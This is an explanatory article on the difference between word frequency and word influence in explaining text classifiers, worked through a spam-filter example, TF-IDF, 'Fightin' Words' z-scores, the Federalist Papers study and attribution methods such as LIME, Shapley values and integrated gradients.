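# Word frequency and word influence in explanations of text classifiers

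## Text classifiers and the two kinds of word display

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "normal", usually with a probability attached. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe other uses, including telling positive reviews from negative ones, identifying the language of a text, and filing research papers under library subject headings. Some classifiers follow handwritten rules, but most learn from examples. People label a collection of texts, and a training procedure identifies which features go with which label.

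People who check a text classifier want to know which words lie behind its decisions. They are usually shown a word cloud, a bar chart, a ranked list, or the text itself with some words coloured in. These displays are of two kinds. In a frequency display, a word's size or rank depends on how often it occurs in the texts of a class. In an influence display, a word's colour, size or rank depends on how much it moved the classifier's output. The two kinds can look the same on the page, but their results match for some words and are nearly opposite for others.

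### How a classifier uses words

A program must represent a text as numbers before it can calculate with it. The simplest scheme, the bag of words, records how many times each vocabulary word occurs in the text, or just whether it occurs, and ignores word order. "Not a scam, an invoice" and "not an invoice, a scam" produce the same bag, so no classifier that works from the bag can tell them apart. Jurafsky and Martin report that for sentiment and a number of other tasks, recording only whether each word occurs, rather than how many times, often improves results.

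A linear classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a number, called a weight. To classify a text, it multiplies each word's weight by the word's value in that text (for example, 1 if present and 0 if absent), adds the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. Each product is that word's contribution. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The word "free" therefore pushes a message towards spam by the same amount in "free money" and in "feel free to call".

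A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers that mix neighbouring words together, so a word such as "free" has no single weight and its effect depends on the words around it. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, trained two models to sort newsgroup posts by topic: a linear classifier on bags of words, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text and responds to short runs of words. The two were similarly accurate, but in the network each occurrence of a word has its own score, so the same word can score high in one line of a post and near zero in another. Transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, let words anywhere in the text affect one another.

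How much context helps depends on the task. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) gives BERT an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 89.3%, against 87.0% for the best linear model and about 83% for naive Bayes, a simple method based on word rates. The paper attributes the gap to context between words, which is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish the cause. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of naive Bayes on 10,000 labelled news articles, and it sorted news into four topics with 89.1% accuracy. A 27-billion-parameter language model working from instructions alone got 89.0%, and a smaller language model that the team trained on the task got 93.3%. The gap between naive Bayes and the instructed language model was much wider when they classified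 Amazon reviews as praise or complaint, with accuracies of 88.2% and 97.8%.

Safety work has produced similar results. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, reports scores of 0.868 for a linear model built on word fragments and short phrases and 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. On a second test set from a different source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. Much of text classification therefore depends on vocabulary, and a filter that uses only words is a reasonable starting point.

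### A spam filter and a four-word message

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 normal ones. The table lists four words from its vocabulary. Each word's ratio is its class rate in spam (the share of spam messages that contain it) divided by its class rate in normal mail.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Normal messages with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 950 | 950 | 1 |
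| invoice | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| meeting | 60 | 300 | 0.2 |
| lottery | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Naive Bayes turns these ratios into a decision. Bayes' rule says that the odds of spam, given the words of a message, equal the odds before anyone looked at the message multiplied by how much likelier those words are in spam than in normal mail. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each class, words turn up independently of one another. Under that assumption the ratios simply multiply:

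odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

If spam and normal mail are equally common, the prior odds are 1 and don't change the result. The odds that a message containing all four words is spam are then 1 × 4 × 0.2 × 20 = 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Naive Bayes is also a linear classifier, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio.

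In *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, McCallum and Nigam pointed out that two models are called naive Bayes. One uses the share of documents that contain a word and includes evidence from absent words. The other counts every occurrence of a word and multiplies only over the words that occur. The filter here simplifies the first model by ignoring absent words. This matters little for "lottery", whose absence would multiply the odds by only 0.98, and more for "meeting", whose absence would multiply them by 1.34.

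It also does no smoothing. If "lottery" had appeared in no normal messages, its ratio would have had a denominator of zero, and that word alone would have determined the classification of every message containing it. Practical systems avoid this by adding a small amount, often 1, to every count. Even with one normal message containing "lottery", the ratio is fragile, because a second would halve it to 10.

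The independence assumption is false for real language. The filter counts words that often appear together, such as "lottery" and "winner", as separate evidence, even though their evidence partly overlaps. McCallum and Nigam explain that the method often classifies well anyway because, with two classes, the label depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, and an inaccurate probability can still fall on the right side. The filter's 0.94 therefore need not match the share of such messages that are spam.

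### The same filter in two displays

A frequency display of the spam class would list "the" first with 950 messages, then "invoice" with 200, "meeting" with 60 and "lottery" with 20. Ranking the words by strength of evidence, meaning the factor by which each one multiplies or divides the odds, reverses this order. "Lottery" comes first with a factor of 20, followed by "meeting", which divides the odds by 5, and "invoice", with a factor of 4. "The" comes last because multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them.

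Makers of word clouds usually delete words like "the". *Exploring the Daschle Collection using Text Mining* (2019) describes removing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "a") from an archive that includes emails, along with "dear", "sincerely" and "regards", then printing the remaining words at sizes proportional to frequency. For the spam filter, this would remove "the", but the sizes of the three remaining words would still show frequency rather than influence. "Invoice" would still be the largest and "lottery" the smallest. "Meeting" would be three times as large as "lottery" in a picture of spam, although it is evidence that a message is not spam.

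An influence display starts from one message and the label the classifier gave it. The most direct way to measure each word's influence is to remove one word at a time and run the classifier again. Without "lottery", the odds of spam for the four-word message fall from 16 to 0.8 and the probability from 0.94 to 0.44, so the label changes to normal. The probability falls to 0.80 without "invoice", rises to 0.99 without "meeting", and doesn't change without "the". A heat map of the message would show "lottery" in a strong spam colour, "invoice" in a weaker shade, "meeting" in the colour for normal mail, and "the" with no colour. Removing "meeting" changes the odds more than removing "invoice" does, but it changes the probability less, because a probability of 0.94 has little room to rise. Ranking the words by change in probability therefore almost, but not exactly, reverses their frequency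 order.

Analysts cannot read such numbers off a table of ratios for a neural classifier, so they use an attribution method, which gives each word in a text an influence score. The best known are LIME, which deletes words and fits a simple model to the results, and Shapley values, which divide credit among the words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general task as dividing the credit for one prediction among the input features. They warn that most of these methods measure a feature against a chosen reference, and that the scores are causal effects only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

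*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, shows how an influence display can reveal a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, a bar chart showed the most influential words, which were also highlighted in the text. They included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

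In that example, "posting" was both common in its class and influential. A word can be both if it is much rarer in the other class, but a frequency display of a single class does not show how often the word appears in the other. The spam filter's counts were invented to make the frequency and influence rankings differ, so they are not evidence that common words generally lack influence.

The form of a word display doesn't show whether it represents word frequency or influence on a classifier. Word clouds usually show frequency, but in *FIND* (2020) the font size of a phrase shows how strongly it activates one of a neural classifier's internal features, regardless of how often it occurs. In *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) made three clouds from the same set of lung cancer papers. One is based on the contributions of words in a trained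 linear classifier. The other two don't involve a classifier. One of these uses word frequencies adjusted by TF-IDF (a weighting that marks down words found in most texts), and the other uses a comparison of class rates.

Labels can also mislead. The Daschle study subtracts a word's rate outside a topic from its rate inside the topic and calls the difference the word's "importance to the topic". That is reasonable as a description of the emails, but a reader would be wrong to take it as importance to a classifier, because the calculation doesn't use one.

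The main difference between the two displays is that a frequency display depends only on the texts, while an influence display also depends on the classifier. If a program that looks only for "lottery" replaced the spam filter, the word cloud of the spam class would not change, but only one word of the four-word message would still be coloured in the influence display.

### Reliance, and importance in one text or in all of them

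Reliance is the degree to which a trained classifier's decisions depend on a word. One can test for it by removing or altering the word and checking whether the decisions change. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a formal version for any input variable. They scramble the variable's values across cases, which keeps its overall distribution but removes any information about the right answer. Then they divide the model's expected error after scrambling by its expected error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. In the spam filter, the ratio for "the" is exactly 1 because its presence never changes the odds.

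Fisher and colleagues prefer "reliance" to "importance" because statisticians use "variable importance" both for claims about a model and for claims about the world. Their measure is based on accuracy, so it is a little narrower than reliance as defined above. A word might change many decisions, half for the better and half for the worse, and leave the error rate unchanged. They also stress that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on quite different variables. Two spam filters trained on the same mail might do equally well, one by relying on "lottery" and the other on the sender's phrasing, and an auditor could not tell which was which from the word counts or the accuracy figures.

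A word's local importance is its importance for one decision, and its global importance is its importance over a whole collection of texts. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can have either without the other, and both cases occur with the spam filter. "Lottery" decides the four-word message, but it occurs in only 21 of the 2,000 training messages, and scrambling it across all 2,000 would alter about 2 in every 100. Scrambling "meeting" would alter about 30 in every 100, but "meeting" has no local importance in a message that does not contain it, because this filter ignores absent words.

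Global importance therefore combines how often a word appears with how much it contributes when it does. *X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies the errors of naive Bayes and other classifiers on spam and phishing messages, measures these separately. It calculates the share of messages in which a feature contributes to the decision for a class and the feature's average contribution in those messages, then combines the two into a ranking. For "lottery", the share would be tiny and the average large.

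## What word counts measure

The numbers in a frequency display come from counting words, but analysts count in several ways, and each can rank a different word first. Term frequency is the number of times a word occurs in one text. Document frequency is the number of texts in a collection that contain the word at least once. In the spam filter's training mail, "the" has a document frequency of 1,900 and "lottery" has a document frequency of 21. Neither measure depends on which messages are spam or on any classifier.

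### TF-IDF and the word "umbrella"

Ranking a text by term frequency usually puts words like "the" first. That is a problem for document search, because a match on "the" is worth almost nothing. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed judging how specific a term is from how people use it rather than from its meaning, and giving matches on rarer terms more value. The usual form of her measure today is inverse document frequency:

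IDF = ln(texts in the collection ÷ texts that contain the word)

A word that occurs in every text has an IDF of ln 1, which is 0. Multiplying by term frequency gives TF-IDF:

TF-IDF = term frequency in this text × IDF

The score is high for a word that is frequent in one document and rare in the collection. Analysts commonly describe it as the word's importance to the document, meaning how well the word represents the document's content.

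Suppose "umbrella" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 10 of the normal ones, and someone adds it to the four-word message from the first section. Each word occurs once in the message, so its TF-IDF equals its IDF. "Umbrella" scores ln(2000/20) = 4.6, the highest in the message and just above "lottery". But it is equally common in both classes, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 1, leaving them at 16.

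In *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025) relate TF-IDF to a test of whether a word's occurrences are concentrated in one document. The two match only under idealised conditions, such as documents of equal length. If the 20 occurrences of "umbrella" had fallen at random among 2,000 messages of equal length, the chance of a given message receiving at least one would be about 1 in 100, and the negative natural logarithm of 1/100 is 4.6. The score therefore reflects how surprising it is to find "umbrella" in this message. The calculation does not use the class labels.

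TF-IDF also causes confusion because many classifiers take it as input. In a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF values, a word's contribution is its weight times its TF-IDF, so a word with a high TF-IDF contributes nothing if its weight is zero. The words with the highest TF-IDF in a message are the classifier's largest inputs, but they may not make the largest contributions.

### Class rates and log ratios

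Comparing a word's frequency across classes requires labeled texts. The rate for a class is usually the share of its texts that contain the word, as in the spam filter, but some analysts instead divide the word's occurrences by the total number of words in the class. The two rates can differ considerably when a few texts repeat the word many times. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts documents because it studies how widely people use a word rather than how often.

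The logarithm of the ratio of two class rates is the log ratio:

log ratio = ln(rate in spam ÷ rate in normal mail)

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. A word five times as common in spam scores +1.61 and a word five times as common in normal mail scores −1.61, whereas the plain ratios are 5 and 0.2.

| Word | Document frequency | IDF | Class rate in spam | Class rate in normal mail | Log ratio |
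|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,900 | 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| invoice | 250 | 2.08 | 20% | 5% | 1.39 |
| meeting | 360 | 1.71 | 6% | 30% | −1.61 |
| lottery | 21 | 4.56 | 2% | 0.1% | 3.00 |
| umbrella | 20 | 4.61 | 1% | 1% | 0 |

IDF puts "the" and "umbrella" at opposite ends of its range, while the log ratio gives them the same score. A word's rate in a single class depends only on that class's texts, so it can't show that "meeting" is a sign of normal mail. Of these measures, the log ratio is closest to the classifier's decision because it depends on the texts and labels of both classes.

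The log ratio does not depend on the trained classifier. It equals the word's weight in the spam filter only because naive Bayes computes each word's weight directly from its rate in each class.

### Common words, rare words and "Fightin' Words"

The log ratio for "lottery" depends on a single normal message. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* how badly chance can distort a list of distinctive words. They looked for the words that most distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000.

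Subtracting one party's rate for each word from the other's produced lists full of function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. "To" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one. The rate of a very common word varies by a large absolute amount from one sample of speech to the next, so chance alone can put it at the top. Deleting stop words works poorly because it removes "her", which has political content in a debate about abortion, and moves other frequent words up the lists, so "Senate" appeared as a Democratic word.

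Log ratios failed in the opposite direction, by favoring rare words. Monroe and colleagues used log odds ratios, which are almost equal to log ratios for uncommon words. Any word that only one party used had an infinite score, so "bankruptcy" ranked among the most Democratic words on abortion and "Chinese" among the most Republican. Adding a small amount to the zero counts still left obscure words at the extremes. Setting a minimum count mostly moves the problem to the rarest words that pass it.

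TF-IDF did no better. If each party's speeches form one long document, a word that both parties used has an IDF of ln(2/2) = 0, however unequally they used it. The same calculation on the spam filter's two classes would give all five words in the table an IDF of 0, including "lottery", because it appears in that one normal message.

The remedy in *Fightin' Words* is to add some imaginary occurrences to each count, which statisticians call a prior, and then to divide the log odds ratio by an estimate of how much it would vary by chance. For classes A and B, let y be the word's count in a class and n the total number of words in that class. Let α be the imaginary occurrences of this word and α₀ the imaginary occurrences of all words together. Then

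δ = ln[(y_A + α) ÷ (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) ÷ (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

variance of δ ≈ 1 ÷ (y_A + α) + 1 ÷ (y_B + α)

z = δ ÷ √variance

A small count in either class makes the variance large and pulls the z-score towards zero.

Suppose the spam and the normal mail each contain 100,000 words, and that "invoice", "meeting" and "lottery" each occur only once in any message that contains them. The example also includes two words with invented counts. "Of" is very common, and "zeppelin" occurs once in all the mail. With α = 0.5 for every word, δ for "invoice" is about ln(200.5/50.5) = 1.38. Its variance is 1/200.5 + 1/50.5 = 0.025, the square root of the variance is 0.157, and z is 8.8.

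| Word | Count in spam | Count in normal mail | Difference per 100,000 words | Raw log ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 2,100 | 1,950 | 150 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| invoice | 200 | 50 | 150 | 1.39 | 8.8 |
| meeting | 60 | 300 | −240 | −1.61 | −11.4 |
| lottery | 20 | 1 | 19 | 3.00 | 3.1 |
| zeppelin | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.7 |

The words "of" and "invoice" tie on difference in rate, and "zeppelin" has the highest raw log ratio. The z-scores put "meeting" and "invoice" well ahead and "zeppelin" close to zero, which is what most people would want from a description of the mail.

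But the z-score of "of" is still above 1.96, the conventional threshold for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Monroe and colleagues had the same problem with "the", "of" and "be" in the Senate speeches. They gave each word imaginary occurrences in proportion to its usual frequency, which they took from Senate speech on many topics. On the Republican list, this replaced words such as "the" and "not" with words such as "infant" and "brutal". If each class of mail gets 100,000 imaginary words in the proportions of all the mail combined, "of" gains 2,025 occurrences per class and its z-score falls to 1.7, while "invoice" gains 125 and still scores 6.6.

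The analyst chooses the size of the prior. Monroe and colleagues used the equivalent of 500 words per party per day, while *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of nineteenth-century American newspapers, draws its prior from its entire corpus. A larger prior pulls the scores further towards zero, so z-scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

The main evidence that the remedy works is that the resulting lists make sense to people who know the abortion debate. That's a fairly weak test, since a plausible word can also reach a list by chance. A better test used speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where nobody would expect a partisan difference. A related version of the method, with a prior that sets most differences to exactly zero, found only a few very small differences in those speeches.

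The method is still in use. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two benchmarks and presents the result as a word cloud. Word size in the cloud reflects neither plain frequency nor influence.

A z-score measures how confident an analyst can be that a word occurs at different rates in two classes. "Lottery" has the largest weight in the spam filter, yet its z-score is far below those of "invoice" and "meeting". Monroe and colleagues explicitly decided against training a classifier because they already knew each senator's party and wanted to learn how party shapes word choice. A classifier instead predicts the party from the words.

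### "Upon" in the Federalist Papers

Word counts have perhaps been most successful at identifying authors. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the 77 newspaper essays. The two men had very similar styles, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words.

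Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that the best single word for telling them apart was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about one-sixth of a time. The ratio is 18 and the log ratio 2.9, close to the figures for "lottery" in the spam filter. The difference is that "lottery" turns up in about 1% of messages, while a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would contain about six occurrences of "upon". Its absence is therefore evidence too. If occurrences are scattered at random through an author's writing (a Poisson model), the evidence from one word is

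log odds for Hamilton = x × ln(h ÷ m) − w × (h − m)

where x is the word's count in the essay, w is the essay's length in thousands of words, and h and m are Hamilton's and Madison's rates per thousand. For a 2,000-word essay with no "upon", this comes to −5.7, or odds of about 290 to 1 for Madison. The Poisson model fits "upon" fairly well, but it fits some other words badly and can exaggerate their evidence. Mosteller and Wallace therefore repeated their analysis with a model that lets an author's rate vary from one piece to another, and it gave much lower odds.

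A word's high rate is of little use if it changes with the topic. The rate of "war" ranged from zero to about 15 per thousand words in both men's papers, depending on the subject. Function words have little to do with topic, so their rates in known papers are a better guide to disputed ones. Mosteller and Wallace tested this by choosing and weighting words on half of the known papers, then scoring the other half. The gap between the two authors on "upon" alone was 3.3 standard deviations in the first half and 3.8 in the second. For a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "language", the gap fell from 2.7 to 0.9, so much of the apparent difference did not carry over to new texts.

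In the main analysis, which used 30 words, a group of eight that included the more common words "to", "of" and "by" supplied more evidence than "upon". Hamilton's and Madison's rates for these words overlap heavily. For example, "to" reached 40 per thousand in 26 of 48 Hamilton papers and 11 of 50 Madison papers. One "to" is weak evidence, but a 2,000-word essay contains 70 or 80 of them. TF-IDF would have given "to" a score of 0 because the word occurs in all of those papers. Researchers on authorship still often start with the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a corpus, according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026).

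Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. Their weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they lowered them to allow for the model's assumptions. Jeong and Rockova (2025) also favoured Madison in *From Small to Large Language Models*. When they predicted who wrote 65 undisputed essays, a linear classifier using counts of selected function words had a squared-error loss of 0.049. The same kind of classifier had a loss of 0.120 at best when it used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from language models such as BERT and Llama 3. The test was small, and the general-purpose embeddings were not trained for the task, but the result suggests that simple counts captured some aspect of style better than the embeddings did.

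The two studies also show that classifiers trained on similar texts can have different leading words. In a preliminary linear analysis, Mosteller and Wallace multiplied each word's weight by the difference between the authors' typical rates, and the product for "upon" was four times the next largest. Jeong and Rockova trained a linear classifier that sets most weights to zero. Only ten words had nonzero weights, and "whilst" had the largest. The rankings aren't strictly comparable, because a weight alone doesn't reflect how often a word occurs. Still, readers could not have identified the words either classifier relied on most from a table of log ratios.

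Mosteller and Wallace could directly measure the effect of a single word in a single essay. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that was missing from the later book edition used in their main analysis. Putting the word back moved the log odds 2.8 towards Hamilton, from −18.0 to −15.2. This shift nearly equals the word's log ratio, 2.9, because they had built their classifier from the authors' word rates.

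## What influence scores measure

Mosteller and Wallace scored No. 58 with and without the missing "upon", and the difference between the two scores was that word's influence. Every influence score comes from a comparison like this. Attribution methods differ in what they put in the word's place, what they do with the other words, and which scale they use for the classifier's output, so two methods can rank the words of one message differently without either being wrong.

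### Removing one word

In a linear classifier, this comparison doesn't require an experiment. An absent word has the value 0, so a word's contribution, its weight times its value, is the difference between the scores with and without the word. In the spam filter, the contributions to the four-word message are the log ratios: 3.00 for "lottery", 1.39 for "invoice", −1.61 for "meeting" and 0 for "the". They add up to 2.77, the logarithm of the message's odds of 16. Statisticians call such a contribution the weight of evidence, which *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes as how much to update the prior log odds in light of the evidence.

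The one-word deletions already tried on the four-word message work for any classifier. The method is called leave-one-out:

leave-one-out score = output for the full text − output for the text without the word

The method removes one word at a time and keeps all the others. It takes little compute, since a text of M words needs M + 1 runs, as Delaunay (2026) notes in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*

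If the output is the log odds, leave-one-out returns exactly the contributions for the spam filter, because deleting a word takes one term out of a sum. If the output is the probability, the same deletions give 0.50 for "lottery", 0.14 for "invoice", −0.05 for "meeting" and 0 for "the". The sizes differ because of the curve that turns log odds into probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds))

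The curve of probability against log odds is steep around log odds of 0 and nearly flat at both ends. Deleting "lottery" moves the log odds from 2.77 to −0.22, across the steep part. Deleting "meeting" moves them from 2.77 to 4.38, a larger change than for "invoice", but on a part of the curve that is almost flat. In a more extreme example from Delaunay, the log odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. For a very confident classifier, a heat map of probability changes can look almost blank.

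Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used another scale, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. If the four-word message really is spam, "lottery" scores 12.4 on this scale, "invoice" 2.7 and "meeting" −0.8. Positive scores have no upper limit, while negative scores can't go below −1. Scores also depend heavily on the probability the classifier originally gave the correct label, since the formula divides by a number that is close to zero when that probability is close to 1. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" averaged 104 in one of their movie-review networks and 3.3 in another.

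A negative score on this scale means that a word pushed the network away from the right answer. Li and colleagues used such scores to find the causes of errors. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which people had labelled negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning the network did much better without that word.

Leave-one-out misses the influence of words that can substitute for each other. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if it contains "lottery" or "jackpot". A message with both stays spam when either word is deleted, so both score 0, although together they decide the label. The same problem occurs when a word is repeated. The filter in the worked example records only whether a word occurs, so if a message contains "lottery" twice, deleting one copy has no effect, while deleting both removes the word's whole contribution of 3.00.

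### LIME and word frequency within a text

LIME deals with part of this problem by deleting many words at once. It makes several thousand copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each, including every occurrence of a selected word. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and fits a linear model to the results by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

Σ weight of copy × (classifier's output − β₀ − sum of β for the words still in the copy)²

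Copies with few deletions get more weight. A word's score is its coefficient β, which compares copies that kept the word with copies that lost it, averaged over many combinations of the other words left in the text.

A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight drops as deletions increase. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a low bandwidth and positive at a higher one.

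They also worked out what LIME returns when the classifier is itself a linear model on TF-IDF values, where the right answer is known. Their derivation assumes a great many equally weighted copies and a long text in which no word dominates. It also assumes normalised TF-IDF, which divides each value by the overall magnitude of the text's TF-IDF values, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest.

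Take a classifier whose output is simply the TF-IDF value of one word, w. LIME draws the number of deletions at random, with every number equally likely, so w survives in about half of the copies, and w and any other given word both survive in about a third. For a long text, the fitted coefficient of w comes to

β ≈ 6 × (A for w − average A for the other words)

where A for a word is the average output over all copies, counting the output as 0 in copies that lack the word.

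- For w itself, half of the copies count. On average these have lost about a third of the text, which raises the value of w by a factor of 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. So A is ½ × 1.22 × TF-IDF.
- For any other word, a third of the copies count. These have lost about a quarter of the text, and the factor is 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. So A is ⅓ × 1.15 × TF-IDF.

Putting these together gives

β ≈ (3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15) × TF-IDF = 1.36 × TF-IDF

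The other words get scores close to 0. When classifiers are added together, LIME's score for a word is the sum of its scores under each classifier, so LIME gives each word in a linear classifier with many weights a score of about 1.36 × weight × TF-IDF.

The constant is approximate. Averaging the growth factors over all the copies, instead of computing them at the average deletion, gives factors of 1.33 and 1.20 and a constant of 1.6. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every word. Mardaoui and Garreau found that 1.36 fitted well when they ran LIME with its default settings on a text with 29 distinct words.

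A word's influence in such a classifier therefore depends partly on how often it occurs in the text. If two words have equal weights and equal IDF, one that occurs three times in the message scores three times as high as one that occurs once. The score also depends on the weight, so a word with zero weight, such as "umbrella", scores zero however often it occurs.

"Posting", the header word that pushed the newsgroup classifier towards atheism, was both frequent and influential. If the classes were the same size, its log ratio in the training examples would be about 4.6, which is higher than that of "lottery", and it is about twenty times as common as "lottery". Ribeiro and colleagues add that deleting the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

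*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes the same quirk in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. LIME gave "Posting" a score of 0.15, which the survey interprets to mean that deleting the word would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. That interpretation is correct for a leave-one-out score, which LIME's scores only approximate. In the four-word message, LIME with equal weights on all copies would give "meeting" a score of −0.23, but deleting the word changes the probability by only 0.05.

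### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a text, imagine starting with no words and adding them one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives:

φ = Σ over sets S of other words: [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [output with S and the word − output with S alone]

M is the number of words in the text, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come first.

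The spam filter gives an empty message a 0.50 probability of being spam. "Invoice" raises the probability by 0.30 if it comes first, by 0.28 if only "meeting" precedes it, by 0.04 if only "lottery" does, and by 0.14 if both do ("the" makes no difference). The average increase, weighted by how often each case arises, is 0.20.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores and a baseline add up to the classifier's output, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the word matters more. LIME's default settings don't guarantee the first or third property. For the four-word message, with equal weights on the copies, LIME's fitted model gives a probability of 0.89 instead of the true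 0.94. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but changes the weights on the copies so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

The formula leaves open what the classifier should do about a word that has not arrived yet. The calculation above deletes it. Lundberg and Lee instead average over the values the word takes in the data, and for a linear classifier (if words occur independently) this gives

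φ = weight × (value in this text − average value)

*An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) derives the matching result for naive Bayes in log odds. The Shapley value is the word's log ratio minus its average over all the texts, while the weight of evidence is the log ratio alone, so the two differ only in their reference point.

With the average message as the reference, "lottery" scores 2.96, "invoice" 1.21 and "meeting" −1.32. The score for "meeting" shrinks most because the word occurs in 18% of the mail, so a message containing it differs less from the average. Absent words now have scores too, so a message without "meeting" gets 0.29 towards spam. A word's frequency in the collection now affects its influence score, even though the classifier has not changed.

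When words tend to occur together, their Shapley values also depend on how missing inputs are filled in. One version of the Shapley value uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, and another fills in the missing inputs independently of the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index. The first version still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference, while the second gave it none. Similarly, if a program looks only for "lottery", the first version could credit "winner" because the two words often appear in the same message.

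Chen and colleagues argue that each version has its use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's top-ranked inputs to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the independent version, which tracks reliance. In a simulated search among 1,000 candidate genes for the 40 that determined a drug response, ranking by the version that follows correlations identified more of the right ones. The independent version is the better choice for learning what a text classifier relies on, but people often label a bar chart "Shapley values" without specifying which version it shows.

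### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. It is quick to compute for a neural network, but it misses an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is responsible for the whole output.

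Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each word's numbers. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains that a word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. The method compares the whole text with the whole baseline, moving all the words from one to the other together, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the two.

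The table gives the scores of the four-word message on the probability scale. The baseline for integrated gradients is the empty message, and the LIME column assumes unlimited copies with equal weights.

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| invoice | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| meeting | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.26 |
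| lottery | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

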